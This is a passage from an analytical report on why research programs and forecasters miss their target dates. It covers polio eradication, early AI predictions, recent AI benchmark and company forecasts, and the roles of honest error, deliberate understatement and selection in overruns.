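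The polio program also set a date, and is now more than a quarter of a century late. In 1988 the disease paralysed about 350,000 children, according to DevelopmentAid's *WHO urges push to wipe out last polio cases*. In 2026 Afghanistan had recorded 42 cases of wild polio by late October (Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026)), and Pakistan had recorded ten by late November (Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026)). That is a great achievement, but the target was zero. The last cases of polio are harder to find than those of smallpox were. Smallpox gave nearly everyone who caught it an obvious rash, so health workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. Polio paralyses only about one in 200 of the people it infects, and the rest can spread it without anyone noticing.

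**A measurable end point** helps outsiders see whether a program is on course, as the comparison between the Genome Project and the Alzheimer's plan suggests, but it does little to help the program meet its date. Few targets are easier to measure than 300 million doses or no polio, and both dates were missed. The current polio target is to stop the wild virus spreading in the countries where it is endemic in 2026, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*. Afghanistan's cases are at twice the 2025 total, so the program seems likely to miss that date too.

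A finish date is easier to forecast when progress accumulates. Once the Genome Project had sequenced a chromosome, that work was done, so its managers could estimate from their pace when they would finish. Polio can return to a country after workers have cleared it. Afghan officials blame this year's rise in cases on refugees returning from Pakistan. The Human Brain Project's results did accumulate, but they produced an atlas instead of a simulation. Apollo succeeded even though a Moon landing can't be partly completed. NASA rehearsed the earlier steps first, with Apollo 8 orbiting the Moon and Apollo 10 flying to within about 16 kilometres of the surface before Apollo 11 landed.

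**Steady money.** No program in the table met its date while badly underfunded, but the Alzheimer's plan missed its date even though its funding grew to nearly nine times the original amount. The polio campaign also had substantial money early on. The Los Angeles Times' *Campaign to Wipe Out Polio* reported that WHO estimated in 1988 that agencies would have to raise their yearly spending on childhood immunisation from $150 million to $500 million, and that the service organisation Rotary had already raised $77.7 million of the $120 million it had pledged. Money seems to have sped up programs most where people already knew what to build more of, such as rockets, sequencing machines and vaccine factories.

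Slack in the schedule may matter as much as any of these. Robert Seamans, one of NASA's leaders in 1961, later recalled that a draft of Kennedy's speech gave 1967 as the landing date. NASA's leaders were alarmed and asked for the end of the decade instead. Apollo, the most famous success in the table, would have missed the 1967 date, with an overrun factor of about 1.2.

Such patterns are easy to find in eleven cases once we know how they ended. A fairer test is whether someone could have used them at the start. A sceptic who asked for a clear method would have been right to doubt the Human Brain Project in 2013, but would have wrongly doubted the Genome Project in 1990, which had no affordable way to do most of its work. Biologists could already sequence DNA, slowly and at a high price, so they needed to make a working method cheaper, and they could measure the cost per letter as it fell.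 Markram's team had no method that would produce a human brain at any price.

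## Has AI research been too hopeful or too cautious about itself?

For most of AI research's history, as with Markram's brain simulation, nobody could say how far away the goal was. The field's pioneers set dates anyway, and nearly all of their best-known dates passed without the predicted result. Since about 2021, outside forecasters have more often been too cautious, and AI systems have done things years before most of these forecasters expected.

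### The early promises

The field takes its name from a proposal that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote in 1955 for a workshop at Dartmouth College the next summer. They wanted to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a "significant advance" on at least one of these goals in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the workshop as one of five case studies. The forecast is hard to score because the proposal didn't define "significant", but researchers were still working on all four goals sixty years later.

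Two of the workshop's participants, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, were much more specific. In an address on 14 November 1957, which they published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they predicted that four things would happen within ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened | Overrun factor |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | 4.0 |
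| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1996 on a generous reading, 2026 on a strict one | 3.9 or 6.9 |
| A computer writes music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | Perhaps the 1990s, but there is no agreed test | About 4, or no score |
| Most theories in psychology take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Not achieved | Over 6.9 |

On a generous reading, a program fulfilled the second prediction in 1996 by proving the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years, though people had stated the conjecture and few mathematicians outside the specialty would call it important. By 2026, AI systems were settling dozens of open questions, and in November they helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The best candidate for the third prediction is a program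 by the composer David Cope. In 1997 an audience in Oregon mistook its imitation of Bach for the real thing, though the listeners were not critics. Whether the fourth came true depends on what counts as a theory. Simon regarded programs that simulate thought as psychological theories, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein call a bold claim for almost anyone but Simon.

Simon and Newell did have evidence. Extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) show that by 1957 one program could find proofs of theorems, another played decent checkers, and several knew the rudiments of chess. Simon warned that such successes were still very few. It took forty more years and vastly faster computers for a program to beat the world chess champion, and nothing in the early successes indicated how long that would take.

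The mathematician Richard Bellman called the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, according to Simon and Newell's 1958 reply to him. Simon never accepted this. In a 1998 email to the computer scientist William Rapaport, he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He has a good case if the point was to say what computers would eventually do, and it has become stronger since he died in 2001. But anyone who had planned on a computer chess champion by 1967 would have had to wait another thirty years.

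In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away, though he later disputed the quotation. Even if the language models of the 2020s qualify, they took more than fifty years to arrive, over six times the longest period in the quotation.

Japan's Fifth Generation project had its own institute and staff, so it is easier to compare with the programs in earlier sections. The government launched it in 1982 as a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason from large stores of knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. The planners wanted translation that was 90% accurate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, and machines that could make 100 million to a billion logical inferences per second. One inference is a step such as concluding that Tom is a mammal because Tom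 is a cat and all cats are mammals.

By 1992 Japan's Fifth Generation computer project had spent more than $400 million. Its engineers had built machines with hundreds of processors, along with the software to program them, and the machines ran at roughly the low end of the planned speed. That speed was supposed to make conversation and translation possible, but the machines could not do either as planned. The Human Genome Project similarly delivered a sequence years before the medicine it was meant to lead to. Almost nobody wanted to buy the Fifth Generation machines, since ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap. When computers did learn to translate well, they used neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, which was not the approach the project had chosen.

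### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

These promises are famous partly because they were so wrong. Most computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s expected human-level AI to take several decades or longer, so Minsky's reported view was not typical.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looked at a broader collection. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. The dates often differed by fifty years, so most of them had to be wrong. Of 62 predictions that the paper attributed to experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The paper reported similar results for non-experts' predictions and for 15 predictions that had already failed.

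Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that AI researchers expect the technology to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had chosen a date within five years of their own expected death. The forecasts more closely matched another joke, that AI is always twenty years away.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake, however. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), Katja Grace showed that it almost certainly relied on the wrong column of a spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, and not whether the person making it was an expert. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong agreed and sorted the predictions again:

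| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups were small, but the people trying to build human-level AI were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it within 10 to 25 years. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic.

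We can't tell from this collection how overoptimistic the forecasters were as a group. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed had failed, the rest were still open, and none could yet have proved too cautious. Lists of missed deadlines have a similar bias. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) covers 23 people who made predictions between 1950 and 2025, and all but one expected something too soon. But if someone predicts a result for 2040 and it arrives in 2026, the forecast is unlikely to appear on such a list because no deadline was missed.

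### Outside forecasters since 2021

More recent forecasts are easier to score because many of them concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. One benchmark, MATH, contains 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. In August 2021 the best AI system could solve about 7% of its test problems. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts, and the median for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual figure was 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected AI to solve about half of the problems until 2025, so it took around ten months instead of nearly four years, an overrun factor of about 0.2.

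The following summer, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger exercise, inviting 169 people to a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

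| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, in July 2025. A year later several AI systems got every problem right. The experts had given the gold-medal result a probability of 8.6%, so their penalty on the Brier score is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. The superforecasters' penalty is 0.95, and a forecast of 50% would have received 0.25.

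The four AI forecasts probably weren't independent mistakes, since one general improvement in language models would raise all the scores. The same forecasters were far too hopeful about green energy, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram, and it cost $7.50.

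Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the predictions 421 people made around the end of 2024 about AI progress over the next year. Most came from the audience of an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
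|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

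The forecasters' predictions were too high on one benchmark, far too low on two and almost exactly right on the others. Their FrontierMath forecast looks more impressive than it was, because OpenAI announced a model that scored 24% while the survey was still open. Their largest error was on revenue, which was nearly double their forecast. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, which explains part of the error, but Epoch AI estimates that a correct one would have raised their forecast only to about $19 billion. So even people who expected extremely fast progress underestimated how much customers would pay for AI.

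The errors in 2026 have mostly been in the same direction. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The starting figure was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3 hours from the general public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

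An earlier survey of the same panel, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. This happened about fourteen months after the survey. The forecast looks like a bad miss only when judged by what it implied for the near future. If the experts thought the chance was the same every year, they were giving it only about 7% by November 2026, and less if they expected AI to improve over time.

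Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third among the 421 forecasters, made ten further predictions in January 2026. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks within the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Cotra reviewed the predictions as of mid-August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Of the easier tasks, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest Olympiad problem, and could probably make a simple story game. Of the harder ones, it had arguably managed the mathematics in a publishable research paper, though not the writing, and it was far from being able to organise a wedding. Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. If the probabilities were right, about five of the ten predictions should come true by December. Roughly four already had by August, a much smaller error than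 those of 2021 and 2022.

Some outside forecasts have been too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, the group estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70% to 90%, an overrun factor of 1.1 to 1.4. That overrun is small compared with those of the programs in earlier sections, and most of the group had expected one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, suggests treating *AI 2027* as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning progress would be slower four times out of five.

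The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds of AI as capable as top experts by 2027, then by 2028, then by the end of 2029, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In 2026 the group moved its forecasts earlier again, and the title of a post it published in November says that the "intelligence explosion", a period of runaway improvement in AI, looks likely in 2027 after all. Forecasters should change their dates when the evidence changes, but anyone planning around these dates would have had to revise the plan several times.

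### Dates that the companies set themselves

Apart from a few industry researchers, the forecasters above could do little to make their predictions come true. AI companies can do much more, and they also gain customers and investors by sounding ambitious, so their record should be kept separate.

The clearest recent success is OpenAI's. On a livestream in October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The Information reported the next day that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had said OpenAI expected to meet these dates. "Plausible" could mean a 30% chance, while "expects" should mean more than 50%. OpenAI now says it has reached its goal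 of creating the intern. Since it calls the intern a goal, it is safest to treat it as a target.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an intern, "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. That task length dates from at least March, when Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described the intern as handling work that would take a person a few days. But in March the company was aiming for an "autonomous" intern, while the September definition has people directing it.

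OpenAI's most quoted figure is that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, and a workday is eight hours. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as more than three days of research output per human day, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not what they produced. Three agents that each spend eight hours on code that turns out to be useless still count as three agent-workdays. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, also cautions that the number may sound like three additional researchers.

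Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, excluding cases with unclear outcomes. The success rate generally rose between January and July. However, among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. This is compatible with the definition, since human interns need help too. But the definition also includes tasks that take several days, and agents would presumably need more help with those. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents did.

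OpenAI therefore met its date, with an overrun factor of about 1.0, on a criterion it chose and measured itself. The definition includes no success rate and no limit on human help, so an outside tester couldn't have determined whether the system met it. The company deserves credit for publishing the figures that make its achievement look smaller, but its successful forecast deserves less weight than Apollo's, which the public could check on television.

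In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was now true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. His March prediction had not been limited to those companies, and it was not true of the software industry as a whole. Anthropic also told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", roughly a system more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has not yet ended. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns this into a testable forecast and argues that it is unlikely to come true, but gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

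Driverless cars are an older example. In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

| Statement | Made | Date given | Outcome | Overrun factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin: driverless cars for ordinary people | September 2012 | September 2017 | Trial rides with a safety driver in April 2017, public rides without one in October 2020 | 0.9 or 1.6 |
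| Musk: a million robotaxis | April 2019 | End of 2020 | A small service with staff on board in June 2025 | Over 3.6 |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Claimed for Anthropic in October 2025, false of the whole industry at the deadline | About 1.2, or a miss |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Not yet due | None |
| OpenAI: research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Reported on time | 1.0 |

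These five cases are not a random sample, and two of them can count as near hits or clear misses depending on the wording. Outside forecasters were surprised by how early results arrived, but none of the five shows a company being surprised in this way by its own result. The best results are for software that a company uses in its own offices and can define for itself, while cars have to work on public roads, where outsiders can see them fail.

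### What changed?

Early and later forecasts about AI came from different people and addressed different questions, so they don't show that AI researchers went from being too hopeful to too cautious. Simon, Newell and the Fifth Generation planners predicted their own success. Most of the later forecasts that underestimated progress came from outsiders with no stake in a particular result. The questions also changed, from when a machine will think like a person to what a test score will be in a year or two.

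The second change should have made forecasting easier. Armstrong and Sotala list the conditions under which experts tend to judge well, such as prompt feedback, repeated tasks, and problems that can be broken into parts. Forecasts of human-level AI met almost none of these conditions, but benchmark forecasts meet most of them, because forecasters have past scores to work from and soon find out whether they were right. This probably helps explain why the forecasts for 2025 were so much closer than those of 2021.

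The errors have mostly been on the low side, and one likely reason is that people expect steady growth where growth is compounding. Suppose the length of task that AI can handle starts at one hour and doubles every six months. Someone who sees it rise from one hour to two, and expects another hour every six months, will predict five hours at the two-year mark, but the correct figure is sixteen. In the institute's tournament, a formula that extended the existing trend did at least as well as the experts and superforecasters. The forecasters who underestimated Cybench seem to have made this kind of mistake, since several argued from how hard the tests looked instead of from the trend in scores.

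Extrapolating trends has been useful because of how AI now makes progress. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes money and hard work, from "insight", which needs a new idea that nobody can schedule. In 1957 AI needed insights. In recent years, developers have improved their systems fairly reliably by training them with more computing power and better algorithms. In this respect, AI has moved from the position of the Human Brain Project to that of the Human Genome Project, because it now has a method that works and a numerical measure of how well it works.

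This advantage may be limited to work that is easy to check. Cotra notes that the tasks in the 2026 predictions were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Progress was much greater in mathematics than in organising events. Strong revenue growth suggests that the gains aren't confined to tests, though customers may be paying mostly for code, which is also easy to check.

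The distinction between grind and insight has also proved less firm than it seemed. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a result that depends on insight, so that mathematicians seldom try to predict when it will come. Fourteen years later, it was settled with the help of AI systems that had improved largely through grind.

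## Why do programs promise more than they deliver?

People forecasting their own programs, whether they were building missiles or testing drugs, have mostly been too optimistic, although outsiders have lately underestimated AI. There are three main explanations. Forecasters may sincerely believe dates that are too early. They may give dates they know are too early to win approval. Or funders may choose the proposals whose estimates happen to be too low, which would produce late programs even if forecasters were honest and right on average.

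### Honest error

The best-known experiments on the planning fallacy used students, who had no funder to impress. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students in their last semester when they would hand in their theses. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 34 days on average and took about 55, or 1.6 times as long. The other four still hadn't finished two semesters later. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and only 18 of the 37 finished by then.

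To test whether students were just saying what sounded good, Buehler and colleagues told some participants in a second experiment that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results. Those students were just as optimistic as the others. On average, students were 74% certain of finishing their academic tasks on time, but they finished 37% of them on time.

In a third experiment, students thought aloud while making a prediction. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the work, and only 3% were about what might go wrong. They hardly mentioned past problems, although most could remember a similar project that had run late. They tended to blame such delays on temporary or unusual circumstances. Large programs can do the same. ITER fairly attributed its latest delay partly to the pandemic, but another unexpected event could cause the next one.

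Buehler and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. Students who only recalled their past assignments before predicting were still too optimistic. Another group also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that might happen. This group predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. As with the Cold War weapons, the correction removed the bias, but individual predictions were still off. The typical student missed by about two days, the same as in the other groups, because some predictions were now too late.

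Theses and computer assignments are much smaller than research programs, so we can't use these experiments to estimate how large the error will be for a fusion reactor. But larger programs have more steps, and small risks add up across them, as in Kahneman and Tversky's example of the building. If a program needs ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of going to plan, the chance that all of them do is 0.9^10, or about 35%. For an 80% chance overall, each step would need a chance of about 98%. A schedule that adds up the ten team leaders' dates will therefore probably slip, even if each leader is right that their own step will probably go to plan.

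Programs also overpromise when directors add up the most likely time for each step instead of the average time. Suppose a program has ten steps, and each takes one month if it goes to plan and three months if it doesn't. The most likely time for every step is one month, so the director promises the result in ten months. But if one step runs late on average, the program takes an average of twelve months, because no step finishes early to make up for the delay.

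Swedish transport planners seem to make honest cost estimates that are too low on average. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, tracked 292 road and rail investments from their first appearance in the national plan. By the time projects were ready for construction, their estimated costs had risen by almost 60% on average, but half had risen by 20% or less, and the most common change was close to zero. Eliasson suggests that the early estimates reflected the most likely cost. That would make them fairly sensible, but planners should have estimated the average cost instead.

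### Deliberate understatement

In July 2003 Kahneman and the business scholar Dan Lovallo argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that sincere overoptimism explains much of why executives' plans fail. Flyvbjerg replied that they underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get projects started. In *Delusions of Success* (2003) he pointed out that transport forecasters had made errors of the same size for 70 years, and he thought honest professionals would have learned from their mistakes in that time.

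This evidence is weaker than it seems. Students in a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues said they had finished about two-thirds of their past projects later than expected, so people can know they are usually late and still not correct for it. Transport planners also get slow feedback, since a large project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to opening.

People who have worked on such projects provide better evidence. One British planner told interviewers, "You know that the budget is too low", but said it was difficult to tell the politicians. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) also describes how Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, published a low budget for the Sydney Opera House and started building before an election so that no successor could stop it. The building cost A$102 million, almost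 15 times the published budget of A$7 million. The architect's son, who has an obvious reason to blame the politicians, says the published budget was an eighth of the real one, which would mean the building cost only 1.8 times the real budget.

Comparing roads with railways gives a more systematic test. Rail projects typically compete with one another for government grants, while road agencies usually receive a block of money to divide among their projects, so rail promoters have more to gain from a flattering forecast. In a study of 234 projects, deliberately slanted forecasts were given as a main cause of error for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Rail costs also overran by about twice as much as road costs. But countries build fewer railways than roads, so rail planners have less chance to learn. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the difference.

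Researchers compete for grants too. The Wilson Quarterly's *Great Expectations* summarises the science writer Stuart Blackman's argument that this competition encourages them to exaggerate how soon their work will pay off. In 1980 *The New York Times* warned readers not to expect immediate miracles from interferons, a group of proteins that scientists hoped would fight cancer. Researchers complained that such public doubts would make it harder to get funding. Their complaint shows they had a motive to sound hopeful, but they may also have been sincere.

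Money can also change what people expect without anyone deciding to lie. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* assumes that people enjoy expecting a task to be easy, and that this pleasure can outweigh the harm from planning badly. It cites experiments in which paying people for accurate predictions reduced the planning fallacy, while paying them to finish quickly made it worse. A laboratory head whose next grant depends on a five-year plan may come to sincerely believe that the work will take five years.

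### Selection without bias

Suppose ten teams apply to build the same device, and every one of them would really take 10 years. Their estimates are unbiased, so some are too long and others too short, with a standard deviation of 3 years. The funder picks the team with the shortest estimate. The lowest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the middle, so the expected promise is

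$$10 - 1.54 \times 3 \approx 5.4 \text{ years}$$

The work takes 10 years, an overrun factor of about 1.9. Nobody lied, and the teams as a group weren't overoptimistic.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for any decision in which people compare uncertain estimates and choose the best. With three equally good options, the winner falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If a funder chose among three of the teams above, the winning team would therefore promise about 7.5 years on average, an overrun factor of only 1.3.

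The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ more, because the option that looks best is then more likely to be the best. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler give the disappointment as 0.54 standard deviations when the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart.

Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the funder's choice can be sound even when the promised date is badly wrong. Suppose the ten teams' true times vary around 10 years with a standard deviation of 1.5. The shortest estimate will then average about 4.8 years, and the chosen team will take about 9. Choosing that team saves about a year compared with picking one at random, but the result still arrives more than four years late.

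Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, used this effect to challenge Flyvbjerg's claim of deception. Flyvbjerg had argued that honest errors would be spread more evenly around zero. Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan, treated the official figures as the true costs and benefits, and added random errors to create estimates. A simulated planner then chose the 100 projects that seemed to offer the most benefit for their cost. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects went about 15% over their estimates on average, and at 50% they went about 30% over.

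Those overruns are similar to many found in studies of real transport projects, so selection could explain much of the record. But Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument, not his conclusion, and that other evidence shows deception does occur. They also found that a stricter approval standard makes the bias worse, because a project then needs a larger error in its favor to be approved.

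### Telling the causes apart

Each explanation makes different predictions about estimates that funders rarely see.

| Estimate | If the cause is honest error | If it is deliberate understatement | If it is selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's private estimate | As early as the public one | Later than the public one | As early as the public one |
| Estimates in rejected proposals | Too early | Too early | Slightly too late on average |
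| A new, independent estimate once the money is secure | Still too early | About right | About right |

In the example with ten identical teams, the nine rejected estimates average about 10.5 years. That prediction is hard to check in practice because nobody learns how long a rejected project would have taken.

There is more evidence about private estimates. The members of Kahneman's curriculum team wrote down their low estimates only for one another, and the clinical investigators who badly misjudged finishing dates were answering a survey that had no bearing on a grant. Neither group had much reason to lie, and nobody had selected the students in Buehler's experiments for their short estimates. Honest error is the best established of the three causes because it appears even where lying and selection are unlikely to play a part.

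A stake in the project may still affect forecasts, although co-investigators in the neurology trials mentioned earlier were no more optimistic than independent experts. *Managerial Differences in Assessing Probabilities of Technical Success for R&D Projects*, a study of industrial research, found that an assessor's relation to a project and rank in the company could both help explain why assessors gave different chances of success. These differences could come from incentives, or just from knowing more about the project.

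Sweden's Transport Administration plans and builds transport projects, and its budget doesn't depend on any one project's estimate. Eliasson, who has posts at both the agency and a university, sees no reason for it to understate costs systematically, yet its early estimates were much too low on average. Its estimates were good once it knew the design and the ground conditions. For 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, final costs averaged only 4% above the estimate at the final go-ahead. This pattern counts against the idea that large overruns require deception. However, the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has assessed it properly, which gives outside promoters a chance to exaggerate.

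### Does optimism do some good?

The economist Albert Hirschman argued that underestimating difficulties could be useful because planners also underestimate their own ingenuity, so the two mistakes can cancel out. They start a project because it looks easy, discover that it isn't, and have to invent a solution. He called this the hiding hand, because it hides the difficulties until it is too late to back out. *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle* (2019) explains that Hirschman accepted the principle has limits, and said only that people stuck with such problems "sometimes even succeed".

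Hirschman drew on eleven projects. In a much larger sample, overoptimistic planners rarely got unexpected benefits that made up for higher costs. More often, benefits were lower than planned and costs were higher. Flyvbjerg (2016), in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, concludes that ignorance leads people to start projects they should not have started.

The hiding hand may work better in research than in construction, because one great discovery can make up for many failures. But if the discovery is valuable enough, an accurate forecast will justify the attempt. Suppose a program costs $10 million and success would be worth $100 million. With a true 20% chance of success, the attempt is worth $20 million on average, twice its cost. With a true 5% chance, it is worth only $5 million, so a team that believes the chance is 20% will start a program that loses $5 million on average. Overoptimism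 helps mainly when people would otherwise be too timid, for instance because a failure that society could easily absorb would end a researcher's career.

Benjamin and Kimmelman, in *The Research Optimist's Defense*, examine five defences of overoptimism among clinical researchers and find none sufficient. One is that optimism does good, as Hirschman thought. Another is that nobody can assess optimism objectively, though the trial forecasts earlier in this report show that this is sometimes possible. A third is that researchers aren't used to thinking in probabilities, so their numbers are hard to interpret. That may excuse a gap of a few points between forecast and outcome, but the gap on finishing dates was 59 points. A fourth is that oversight cancels out any harm, but the Dutch ethics committee improved only one planned effect in 50 trials. The last is that nothing can be done about optimism,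 though Buehler's fourth experiment did remove it, at least from the average prediction for a small task.

Optimism does more harm when other people rely on a forecast to decide when they will be safe. A researcher who expects to succeed in five years and takes ten may still have done something worthwhile that a more realistic person would never have tried. But an AI company that scheduled a dangerous system around its alignment team's five-year forecast could put people at risk if the work took ten.

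A program can keep one date to motivate its team and give a different date to the people who depend on its results. Deadlines do affect behaviour. In Buehler's second experiment, 81% of the students with an external deadline met it, while only 39% met their own, earlier prediction. A team might work towards a five-year target while everyone else plans for ten. This only works if people outside the team know that five years is a target.

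### Correcting a stated date

If a team's forecast is wrong because of an honest mistake, the team will probably welcome a correction. It can look at what delayed similar programs and estimate how long its own project would take with similar delays. It also helps to ask whether a forecast date is the most likely date or the average of the possible dates. The corrected forecast will still have a wide margin of error, so anyone who needs the result by a certain day should allow for more than the average delay.

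A fixed correction may stop working if sponsors understate the time on purpose. Suppose a program will take eight years and its sponsor promises four. A funder who doubles every promise gets the right answer until sponsors notice and start promising two. Flyvbjerg argues that people who deliberately skew their forecasts have little reason to adopt the outside view, so the funder has to get its estimate from someone who gains nothing from approval. The funder can also make sponsors bear part of the cost. The UK Department for Transport proposed that local authorities should pay at least 10% of a scheme's cost, at least half of any overrun within a set allowance, and all of any overrun beyond it.

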